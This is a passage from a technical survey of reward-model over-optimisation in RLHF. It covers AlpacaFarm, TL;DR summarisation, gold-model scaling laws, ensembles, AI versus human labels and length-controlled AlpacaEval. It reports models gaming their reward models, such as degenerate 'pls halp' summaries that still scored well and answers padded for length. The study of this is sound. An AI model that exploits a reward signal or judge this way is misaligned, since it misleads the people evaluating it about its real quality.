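To see why, let u be the fraction of the SFT model's possible outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-n makes that output n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. Over the outputs it selects, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of this factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

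Best-of-16 is therefore 1.8 nats from the SFT model and best-of-1024 is 5.9, so 64 times as many samples add only about 4 nats. PPO moved Stiennon and colleagues' final models much further from their SFT models, by 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion one. Best-of-n would need more than 3 million samples per post to reach 14 nats.

KL distance from the SFT model is useful for following one method's progress, but not for comparing PPO with best-of-n, because a greater distance doesn't necessarily mean more over-optimisation. When a PPO model and a best-of-n model had the same average reward, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers judged the two models' summaries about equally good, although the PPO model was further from the SFT model. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO both improved and over-optimised at greater KL distances than best-of-n did. Some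 changes to a model add distance without affecting its reward.

### The rise and fall on TL;DR

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO models against an earlier version of theirs, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with those written by Reddit users. The labellers' preference for the models' summaries rose with light optimisation, but with more it fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices.

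Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a model 250 nats away. For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, the summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer". Summaries of unrelated posts, about gymnastics and about a girlfriend's ex, reuse much of this wording, and many end with "pls halp". These endings may exploit the same kind of error as the added question on r/tifu, though the researchers did not test this. They note that the summaries still roughly convey the content of the posts, so a check on content alone might have missed the problem.

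The final PPO models, at 18 and 14 nats from the SFT model, probably avoided the worst of this because they stayed within the range covered by the final reward model's training data. That data included more than 8,000 comparisons of summaries from two PPO models that were about 9 and 19 nats from the SFT model.

The fall in win rate showed up on TL;DR because people graded the summaries and the researchers tested several strengths of optimisation. If the reward model had also graded the summaries, the win rate would have kept rising.

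### AlpacaFarm with and without noise

Dubois and colleagues ran a similar test with three kinds of annotator: crowdworkers, the simulated pool with its random flips, and a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. For each, they tracked the win rate as they trained for more PPO steps or drew more samples for best-of-n and expert iteration. They later added two combinations, tested only with best-of-n, to separate the effect of the flips from that of using 13 annotators. Variability is the measure of inconsistency used earlier for the simulated pool.

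| Source of training labels | Variability | Win rate as the search continues |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Rises, then falls |
| Pool of 13, with 25% flips | 43% | Rises, then falls |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 26% | Keeps rising |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, with flips | not given | Seems to rise, then fall |
| Single GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 10% | Keeps rising |

A researcher who relied on the plain GPT-4 prompt would greatly overestimate how long methods can go on optimising. They would also wrongly conclude that best-of-1024 is much better than PPO, when the crowdworkers ranked PPO higher.

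The last two columns show that the flips matter more than the variety of annotators. Methods kept improving with both sources that had no flips but appeared to over-optimise with the two that did. The effect was strongest, though, when Dubois and colleagues combined flips with the full pool of annotators.

A weakness of the experiment with the plain GPT-4 prompt, however, is that GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training data and to grade the results, so any quirk of GPT-4's that the reward model learned would have counted as an improvement. People grading the same models might have found that they got worse.

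Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels cause over-optimisation by making the reward model worse. With unlimited labels, a reward model could average out the flipped ones and still rank every pair correctly, but AlpacaFarm has only 10,000 labels. A label with a 25% chance of being flipped carries at most a quarter of the information of a clean one, so the reward model learned from the equivalent of at most 2,500 clean labels. If they are right, collecting more labels should delay over-optimisation.

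### How much the match proves

The simulator agrees with people partly because its noise level was chosen to make it do so. Dubois and colleagues tried randomly flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the simulated labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. The result shows that noise can cause a rise and fall like the one seen with human labels, but doesn't establish that noise was the cause there.

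Noise does not seem to fully explain why the human labels led to over-optimisation. The simple error model used earlier assumes that a label is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. Starting from the pool's 26% variability, it correctly predicts that flipping 25% of labels raises variability to 43%. For 17.5% flips, it predicts about 39%, which is more than the crowdworkers' 35%. A flip rate of about 12% would have matched the crowdworkers. Yet the human labels produced over-optimisation, and the simulated labels with 17.5% flips did not. If Dubois and colleagues tested the flip rates on the full pool, as seems likely, something besides inconsistency must have made the human-trained reward model easier to exploit. One possible reason is that human preferences are harder for a reward model to learn than GPT-4's.

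PPO peaks at a similar point in the two pipelines. This is better evidence for the simulator than the best-of-n results, because Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate by looking at best-of-n.

The models may have been exploiting different errors, though, since two win-rate curves can have the same shape even when the outputs are going wrong in different ways. With human labels, PPO's average output shrank from 683 characters at step 40 to 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200, whereas with simulated labels it grew from 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80.

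Random flips also affect obvious choices as often as close ones, whereas human disagreement depends on the post and the pair. On TL;DR, two labellers agreed 71% of the time on pairs from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but only about 60% of the time (with a standard error of 6 points) on pairs from the feedback-trained model of the same size. Random flips weaken the reward model's evidence against terrible outputs, which a hard search is likely to find if the model scores them too highly. Disagreement in human labels is more likely to make the model's ranking of two decent outputs unreliable.

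### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracing these curves with human judges is expensive because each point needs its own set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the gold score at every stage. The prompts were general instructions, as in AlpacaFarm.

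The gold model always labelled the higher-scoring output as better, so the labels contained no noise, yet gold scores still rose and then fell. Over-optimisation therefore does not require noise, which makes the result with the plain GPT-4 prompt look like a special case. AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters, more than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, and larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also extended best-of-n to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, while AlpacaFarm stopped at 1,024, or 5.9 nats, so the GPT-4 curve may have ended before scores began to fall. In a talk about AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues said the curve showed "little to no overfitting", which is slightly more cautious than the paper's statement that there was none.

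With d as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

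The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL distance. This allows a rough check on AlpacaFarm, where Dubois and colleagues found that the best n was about 16. If the gain peaks there, at a KL distance of 1.8 nats, best-of-1024 should keep only about 36% of best-of-16's gain over the SFT model. But the reported human win rates are nearly equal, at 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1024. Either best-of-n over-optimised much less with human labels than the formula predicts, or the 50.7% is actually a result for best-of-16, as suspected in the previous section.

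Larger proxies and more labels both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

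A gold model can't reveal every kind of exploitation. It measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but labels can also depart from what people want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only looks correct. The proxies and the gold model may also share errors, since they all started from GPT-3 models. Exploiting a shared error raises both scores, so it looks like progress in the experiment.

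### Remedies tested on AlpacaFarm's data

AlpacaFarm made such experiments possible outside large companies, because its authors released a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on their crowdworkers' labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used it as the gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data from different random seeds and combined their scores in one of three ways:

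- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the five

The idea is that five reward models are unlikely to all overrate the same output. Averaging their scores gives only partial protection, because one very high score can raise the mean.

With best-of-n sampling, using an ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its reward models prevented over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, both with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. Using the mean score failed when labels were flipped. Compared with a single proxy reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped labels. Those gains are measured at the end of the search, when the gold score under a single proxy has already fallen from its peak, so a researcher who stopped at the peak would gain less from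 an ensemble.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single proxy, the coefficient had to be 20 times larger, and performance dropped noticeably.

Later results show that ensembles do not reliably prevent over-optimisation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that an ensemble failed to prevent it when each reward model trained for one pass over the data, and that at least three passes were needed. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a test on AlpacaFarm data with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B. PPO over-optimised both with a single proxy and with the lowest score from an ensemble, and did so earlier than on a larger dataset. Only the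 paper's own regularised method kept improving.

Both ensemble studies flip 25% of their labels to make them realistic. Dubois and colleagues chose that rate because it produced over-optimisation, and it has since become a standard estimate of human error. Coste and colleagues justify it by noting that annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. But if each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, two labels for the same pair disagree 37.5% of the time. Based on the error rates estimated earlier, 25% is about right for AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers but too high for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers.

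Another remedy is to collect new labels on the trained model's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, with eight random seeds for most configurations. They used a 410-million-parameter language model, much smaller proxy reward models and AlpacaFarm's human-trained reward model as the gold standard. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but was still present in the fourth, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third. Restarting from the SFT model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's model, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

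Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions, so by the fourth round this reward model had four times as much data as one that used only the latest labels. Some of its advantage probably came from having more data, not from seeing newer outputs.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. If k rounds share a fixed total distance d, their PPO formula gives an extra gain of β · d · log k over a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Wolf and colleagues gave every round a full 6,000 PPO steps rather than dividing a fixed distance between rounds, so their results fit the prediction only loosely.

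### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward instead of training a separate reward model, but that reward can be wrong too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's outputs to the human answers in the dataset. As KL distance grew, win rates again rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. Correcting for output length during training changed the win rates but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

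*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts a limit on what any method can gain from a given set of labels. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Ignoring constant factors, further optimisation can't help once K exceeds log M. The relationship closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, for both clean and noisy labels. It also suggests that collecting more labels is an expensive way to raise the limit. Going from AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by only about 12%.

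### When a paper reports one win rate

Most comparisons on TL;DR and AlpacaEval give a single win rate for each method, which can't show whether the model is before or after its peak. For example, Huang, Xia and colleagues designed a method that updates the reward model during training to reduce over-optimisation, but compared it with other methods by final win rates. In their dialogue experiments, models trained with this method moved further from their starting point than models trained with ordinary RLOO and still won more often. The updated reward models matched the preference labels in a test set 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the original.

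Huang, Xia and colleagues conclude that their method allows more aggressive optimisation without over-optimisation. But a more accurate reward model would raise the win rate at every stage of training, even if the win rate still peaked and fell. Measuring win rates at several points in each run, with a judge not used in training, would distinguish between these explanations.

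## Do models trained on simulated preferences please real people?

AlpacaFarm is a tool for choosing a method, which researchers then use to train a new model on human labels. Simulated labels are so much cheaper that many developers would like to skip the training on human labels. Whether they can depends on what people think of models trained on simulated labels, and people did not judge any such models in the ranking experiment.

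### AlpacaFarm's transfer test

Dubois and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with PPO. They took their best model trained on the noisy simulated labels and a comparable one trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers with Davinci003's.

| Model | Source of preference labels | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55% |
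| Best-of-16 | Crowdworkers | 51% |
| PPO | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT 10k | None | 44% |
| PPO | Pool of 13, with 25% flips | 43% |

The difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so training on the noisy simulator's labels had no detectable effect on how often people preferred the model's outputs. Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by 6 points over SFT, a little over half of the 11-point gain from human labels.

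Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Random flips make the simulator behave more like a crowd, including in over-optimisation, but they also make its labels less useful for training. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy pool for choosing between methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the flips, because the GPT-4 prompt lacks both the flips and the pool's ChatGPT and Davinci003 annotators.

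The kind of labelling error probably matters more than the amount. Crowdworkers' random mistakes partly cancel out, but a preference peculiar to GPT-4 recurs across many pairs, and the reward model learns it as if it were quality. Inconsistency can't fully explain the result, because crowdworkers were far less consistent than the GPT-4 prompt and their labels still trained the best model. Agreement on single labels doesn't explain it either, since the GPT-4 prompt agreed with crowdworkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

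The human labels also had an advantage because Dubois and colleagues used the same small group of crowdworkers to label the training data and to judge the final results. PPO could therefore learn that group's particular tastes. With a different group of judges, the gap between 55% and 50% might have been smaller.

### AI labels against human labels on TL;DR

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a similar comparison on TL;DR with many more labels. The abbreviations stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. The researchers took OpenAI's set of about 92,000 pairs of summaries and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model that had already been through SFT on Reddit users' summaries.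 For this training they used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

The labelling prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human labellers do. PaLM 2 L wrote out its reasoning about the two summaries, and the researchers then read off the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results. Each label was therefore a split such as 60/40, from which the reward model could learn how strong the preference was. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair this way cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a person.

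The final judges were people, with three raters ranking the summaries of each post.

| Comparison | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% |

The difference between 71% and 73% is not statistically significant. Correcting for length lowered these figures to 59% and 61% and the head-to-head figure to 47%, so the two kinds of label remained close.

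A language model had some influence on the outcome because it helped choose the final version of each model. Lee and colleagues took four high-scoring candidates from training, asked an LLM judge to compare them with SFT, and read a dozen examples themselves. They did this for both kinds of label, but it may have slightly favoured the model trained on AI labels.

People's ratings of the summaries are much better evidence than the AI labels' agreement with human labels. PaLM 2 L matched the human label on 78% of pairs, which Lee and colleagues compared favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had measured among people. But they tested PaLM 2 L only on pairs where the original labeller had been highly confident, and people probably agree more on those too. The reward models' accuracy was also misleading. The model trained on AI labels matched 74% of held-out human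 labels and the one trained on human labels matched 79%, yet raters liked the resulting summaries equally. Lee and colleagues also compared two labelling prompts, and 59% of the time raters preferred the summaries from the prompt that produced the less accurate reward model.

### Why the two studies differ

Under the Bradley-Terry model, AlpacaFarm's win rates of 55% and 50% imply that people would prefer the model trained on human labels in about 55% of direct comparisons. Lee and colleagues found 50%. Some of this difference could be due to chance. They collected about 2,000 sets of rankings across all their experiments, and if 500 covered this comparison, the 95% interval around their 50% would be about 46% to 54%.

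The task may also have helped, because a language model can follow a written standard more easily than it can guess people's unstated preferences. OpenAI's labellers and PaLM 2 L both worked from detailed definitions of a good summary, whereas Dubois and colleagues told crowdworkers to rely ultimately on their own preferences.

However, Lee and colleagues found the same near-tie on helpful dialogue, where the standard is much looser. Raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the SFT baseline 63% of the time and the one trained on human labels 64% of the time. In direct comparisons, they chose the AI-trained model 52% of the time. This suggests that AlpacaFarm's gap comes partly from who judged the models. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, then used their own raters for the final comparison. Their human-trained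 models therefore lacked the advantage, which AlpacaFarm's had, of being judged by the same raters who had labelled their training data. No experiment has measured how much of the gap this explains, but it is a good reason not to treat AlpacaFarm's 5 points as the general loss from replacing people.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training a reward model on human and language-model labels together. The resulting summaries beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, and raters had no clear preference between the two sets of summaries. When the labels are simply pooled, people label pairs that a language model would have labelled correctly anyway.

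*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead sends people only the pairs that the language model probably got wrong. It has a language model label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was given. It keeps the labels with strong agreement and reverses those with strong disagreement. People label doubtful pairs in between, and the process repeats with the improved labels.

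On TL;DR and a dialogue dataset, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. But if the language model consistently makes the same mistake, the reward model will learn it and agree with the wrong label, so the pair won't be sent to a person for correction. People do check a sample of the pairs where the reward model strongly agrees with the label, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, so these checks are more likely to reveal a badly misunderstood task than a mild bias.

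Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also report that DPO models trained on the corrected labels outperformed models trained on all-human labels. This is possible, because the procedure may remove some of the inconsistency in human labels. But the result would be evidence about what people like only if people judged the outputs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found that people and language models label better together. In its two sets of results, language models alone agreed with trusted human labels 75% and 63% of the time, and people working without such tools agreed 81% and 76% of the time. Human-guided labelling by language models reached 87% and 77%, and adding relevant past examples for each pair raised this to 93% and 84%. These figures measure only the labels, and better agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a model that people prefer, as Lee and colleagues' reward models showed.

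### Labels from weaker models

Afzali and colleagues went further in their March 2026 paper and used annotators much smaller than the models they were training. They fine-tuned models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in each dataset, then had them label the remaining 70%. The annotator gives each output a score, much as a reward model does, and the difference between the two scores, Δ, sets the weight of the pair in training:

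weight = 2 × (σ(Δ) − 0.5)

A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0, a score difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The larger model therefore learns mostly from the pairs on which the annotator was confident. The baseline was ordinary DPO with human labels on the same 70% of pairs.

| Model trained | Human labels | Weighted weak labels | Difference (points) |
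|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 53.7% | 59.5% | +5.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 52.6% | 59.1% | +6.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 57.5% | 57.7% | +0.2 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 57.0% | 56.6% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 51.8% | 60.3% | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 55.0% | 62.7% | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61.2% | 64.4% | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.2% | 66.0% | +1.8 |

These are win rates on TL;DR against each model's own SFT version. The weak labels did at least as well as human ones in seven of the eight cases, which is surprising because the annotators that produced them matched the human label only about 61% of the time. The differences for the largest models could easily be due to chance, since their scores varied by about 2 to 5 points (one standard deviation) between parts of the test set.

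The comparison isn't quite even, because Afzali and colleagues also used each kind of label to choose the example summaries for SFT. The models trained on human and weak labels were therefore compared against different SFT versions, and a worse SFT version would raise a model's win rate. When they compared the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models directly, the one trained on weak labels still won on more than half of the posts.

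A reward model, not a person, judged all of these comparisons. The model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), was trained on the TL;DR comparisons, among other datasets. Its model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, reports 71% accuracy on summary comparisons. The judge and the weak annotators are thus small models trained to predict labels from the same collection, and they may well have learned the same easy features. Confidence weighting gives the most influence to the pairs where such features are clearest.

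In one published example, the model trained on weighted labels was given a post of about 60 words on a breach of trust. It wrote a "summary" of about the same length, addressed to the person who wrote the post, and the reward model gave it a high score.

Afzali and colleagues used GPT-4, a partly independent judge, to grade the largest OPT and Qwen models on TL;DR, each trained with three variants of DPO. Training on weighted weak labels beat training on human labels in five of the six cases, so the advantage does not depend entirely on the OpenAssistant model. It is still unknown whether people would prefer these summaries.

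### When one kind of model labels and grades

AlpacaFarm shows that using similar models to label training data and evaluate the results can be misleading. The simulated evaluator scored PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels 10 points higher than SFT, but the crowdworkers in the transfer test liked it no better than SFT.

This probably happened because PPO learned preferences specific to the simulated annotators as well as those they share with people, and the evaluator, which used the same annotators, counted both as improvement. Grading with a new prompt does little to prevent this if the underlying model is the same, because most of the disagreement within AlpacaFarm's annotator pool came from differences between models. Grading with a different model is better, though that model may share some of the annotators' biases.

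This problem is less serious when comparing methods that all learn from the same labels, since each can learn the annotator's biases. It is most serious when comparing sources of labels. If GPT-4 grades a model trained on GPT-4's labels against one trained on human labels, only the first has been trained on the judge's preferences. This is why the human raters in Lee and colleagues' study matter so much.

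Some studies use no human raters. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from ten LLM judges to predict the preferences of a language model prompted to play 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The best system explained about 58% of the variation in the characters' scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges. This shows that some prompted models can predict the ratings of others, but not how well either group matches the people the characters are meant to represent.

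### Does the annotator have to be stronger?

AlpacaFarm assumes that the annotator is much stronger than the model being trained. This is also true when a company adapts a small open model using labels from a leading commercial one, but not when developers train the leading models themselves. If those developers use their own model to label its outputs, it may miss the same errors that it makes. It can give a high rating to a false statement it generated, and training will then reward that statement.

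Still, an annotator can be useful without being stronger than the model it helps train. Lee and colleagues repeated their TL;DR experiment with an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the annotator, the same size as the model they were training. The annotator matched confident human labels only 63% of the time, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position whichever order the summaries came in. But people preferred the resulting summaries to SFT's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large annotator. Averaging over both orders probably helped, since a preference based only on position then becomes a label close to 50/50 and has little effect on the reward model.

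Results improved when the reward model was left out and PaLM 2 XS rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred those summaries to SFT's 74% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the annotator and the starting model were exactly the same, and people still preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time, so a model can evidently recognise some improvements that it doesn't reliably make on its own.

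However, these starting points left a lot of room for improvement. The summariser had learned from Reddit users' uneven summaries, and the dialogue model had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Developers of the strongest models start from systems that have already made the easy improvements, so they need an annotator that can detect subtler ones. Afzali and colleagues' results are not encouraging here, because the advantage of weak labels over human ones mostly shrank as the trained model grew. Their annotators also needed tens of thousands of human labels for training. For a developer with no stronger model to consult, the approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where people guide and correct the language model's labels, is more promising.

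## How much of the measured gain is length?

People and language models both tend to prefer longer outputs, so a method can raise its win rate by making a model write more. Stiennon and colleagues filtered the TL;DR posts to limit this effect, but their feedback-trained models still learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit users did, because labellers preferred longer summaries. The researchers estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model and the supervised model of the same size.

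*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* controlled for length by fitting a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths as inputs. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between two equally long summaries. This correction lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70% to about 65%. That model also beat its supervised counterpart at every summary length, so most of its advantage came from something other than length.

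Length can account for much more than a third of a measured gain. In Lee and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, correcting for length removed more than half of the AI-trained model's lead over SFT. The effect was larger in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment on news articles, where labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and a regression predicted that they would score only 5.68 at the reference's length. Length therefore accounted for about four-fifths of their lead over the reference summary.

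The TL;DR reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. On pairs of summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, labellers chose the longer one 56% to 57% of the time, and the reward model about 60%. The researchers also asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for other people. (The paper's detailed table gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made it longer, the rates were almost equal, at 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people. A policy trained with PPO against this reward model is therefore rewarded much less reliably for useful cuts than for useful additions.

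### Longer answers in AlpacaFarm

TL;DR summaries of under 48 tokens leave little room for padding. AlpacaFarm's models could write up to 300 tokens, and preference training made their answers longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, best-of-16 raised the average to 565 characters and PPO raised it to as much as 683. For example, when asked to name the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed them in a sentence, while the PPO model numbered them and explained each one.

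Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. They preferred outputs containing lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Dubois and colleagues saw this similarity as an advantage of the simulator, since models trained in simulation would then develop much the same tendencies as models trained on human labels. But because both kinds of annotator reward length, comparing simulated and human win rates can't show how much of a gain comes from it.

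Length alone was not enough to win comparisons, though. LLaMA without fine-tuning wrote the longest answers, at 951 characters, and people preferred them only 6.5% of the time. Binary FeedME made the SFT model's answers about a third longer, and people liked them less. PPO's 11-point gain with people must therefore reflect more than longer answers, but Dubois and colleagues did not correct the gain for length, so the share due to length is unknown.

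Length also helps explain PPO's narrow lead over ChatGPT with crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, to bring its answers closer in length to those of their own models, but its answers averaged only 333 characters, about half the length of PPO's. When they later tested ChatGPT without the cap, using a slightly different simulated annotator, it won 89% of comparisons and PPO won 44%. In AlpacaFarm's simulator, PPO had won a similar 47%, but ChatGPT had won only 61%, so the cap was probably responsible for most of the difference in ChatGPT's scores. PPO's narrow lead with crowdworkers is therefore weak evidence that it was the better model.

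### How a prompt moves the AlpacaEval score

The uncapped ChatGPT result comes from AlpacaEval, the public leaderboard built on AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions. Version 2.0 replaced Davinci003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison model, and the *alpaca eval* package also uses GPT-4 Turbo as its default judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

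AlpacaEval originally did not adjust for length, because crowdworkers had shown a preference for longer answers similar to that of its automatic judge. That reasoning is sound when answers vary in length for ordinary reasons. On a public leaderboard, however, developers can lengthen answers to score well, and extra length may then no longer indicate a better answer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily this could happen in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They ran each model once with its standard prompt, once with a request to be concise while keeping all the necessary information, and once with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives the ordinary win rates and the length-controlled ones explained below.

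| Model | Win rate | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
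| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score from just below GPT-4's standard score to well above it. Neither change involved training, yet the 41-point difference for GPT-4 Turbo is about four times PPO's gain over SFT in AlpacaFarm.

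### The length-controlled win rate

The correction asks what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the comparison model's. Like Stiennon and colleagues' method, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences and then removes the part due to length. For each instruction, the regression predicts

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

where σ is the logistic function.

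The model term, θ, measures how strong the model is relative to GPT-4 Turbo, apart from the effects of length and the particular instruction.

In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of GPT-4 Turbo's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so the first standard deviation of extra length matters far more than the third. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this model with this judge.

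The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder to win on than others. For example, GPT-4 Turbo may be much stronger at coding than at giving advice. Each instruction has a difficulty γ, and ψ describes how strongly that difficulty affects the tested model.

Suppose that θ is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, which makes the tanh feature 0.76. On an instruction whose own term is zero, the predicted raw win rate is

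σ(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) = σ(0.41) = 60%

Setting the length term to zero leaves

σ(−0.2) = 45%

The model appears to beat GPT-4 Turbo, but the regression predicts that it would lose if the answers were equally long. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the raw figure would rise only to 64%, and the controlled figure would stay at 45%. On an instruction with a term of −0.5, the raw figure would be 48% and the controlled figure 33%. The published score is the average of the controlled predictions over all 805 instructions.

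Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues wanted the result to behave like a win rate, so GPT-4 Turbo still scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 45% into 55%. They estimate the difficulties once from many models and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

The correction had a large effect on models trained with alignment methods. A Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16 averaged 2,616 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 34.9%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and had 15.8%. The correction removed this 19-point lead, putting the Mistral model at 30.0% and GPT-4 at 30.2%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were mostly open ones trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had optimised for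 length, deliberately or not.

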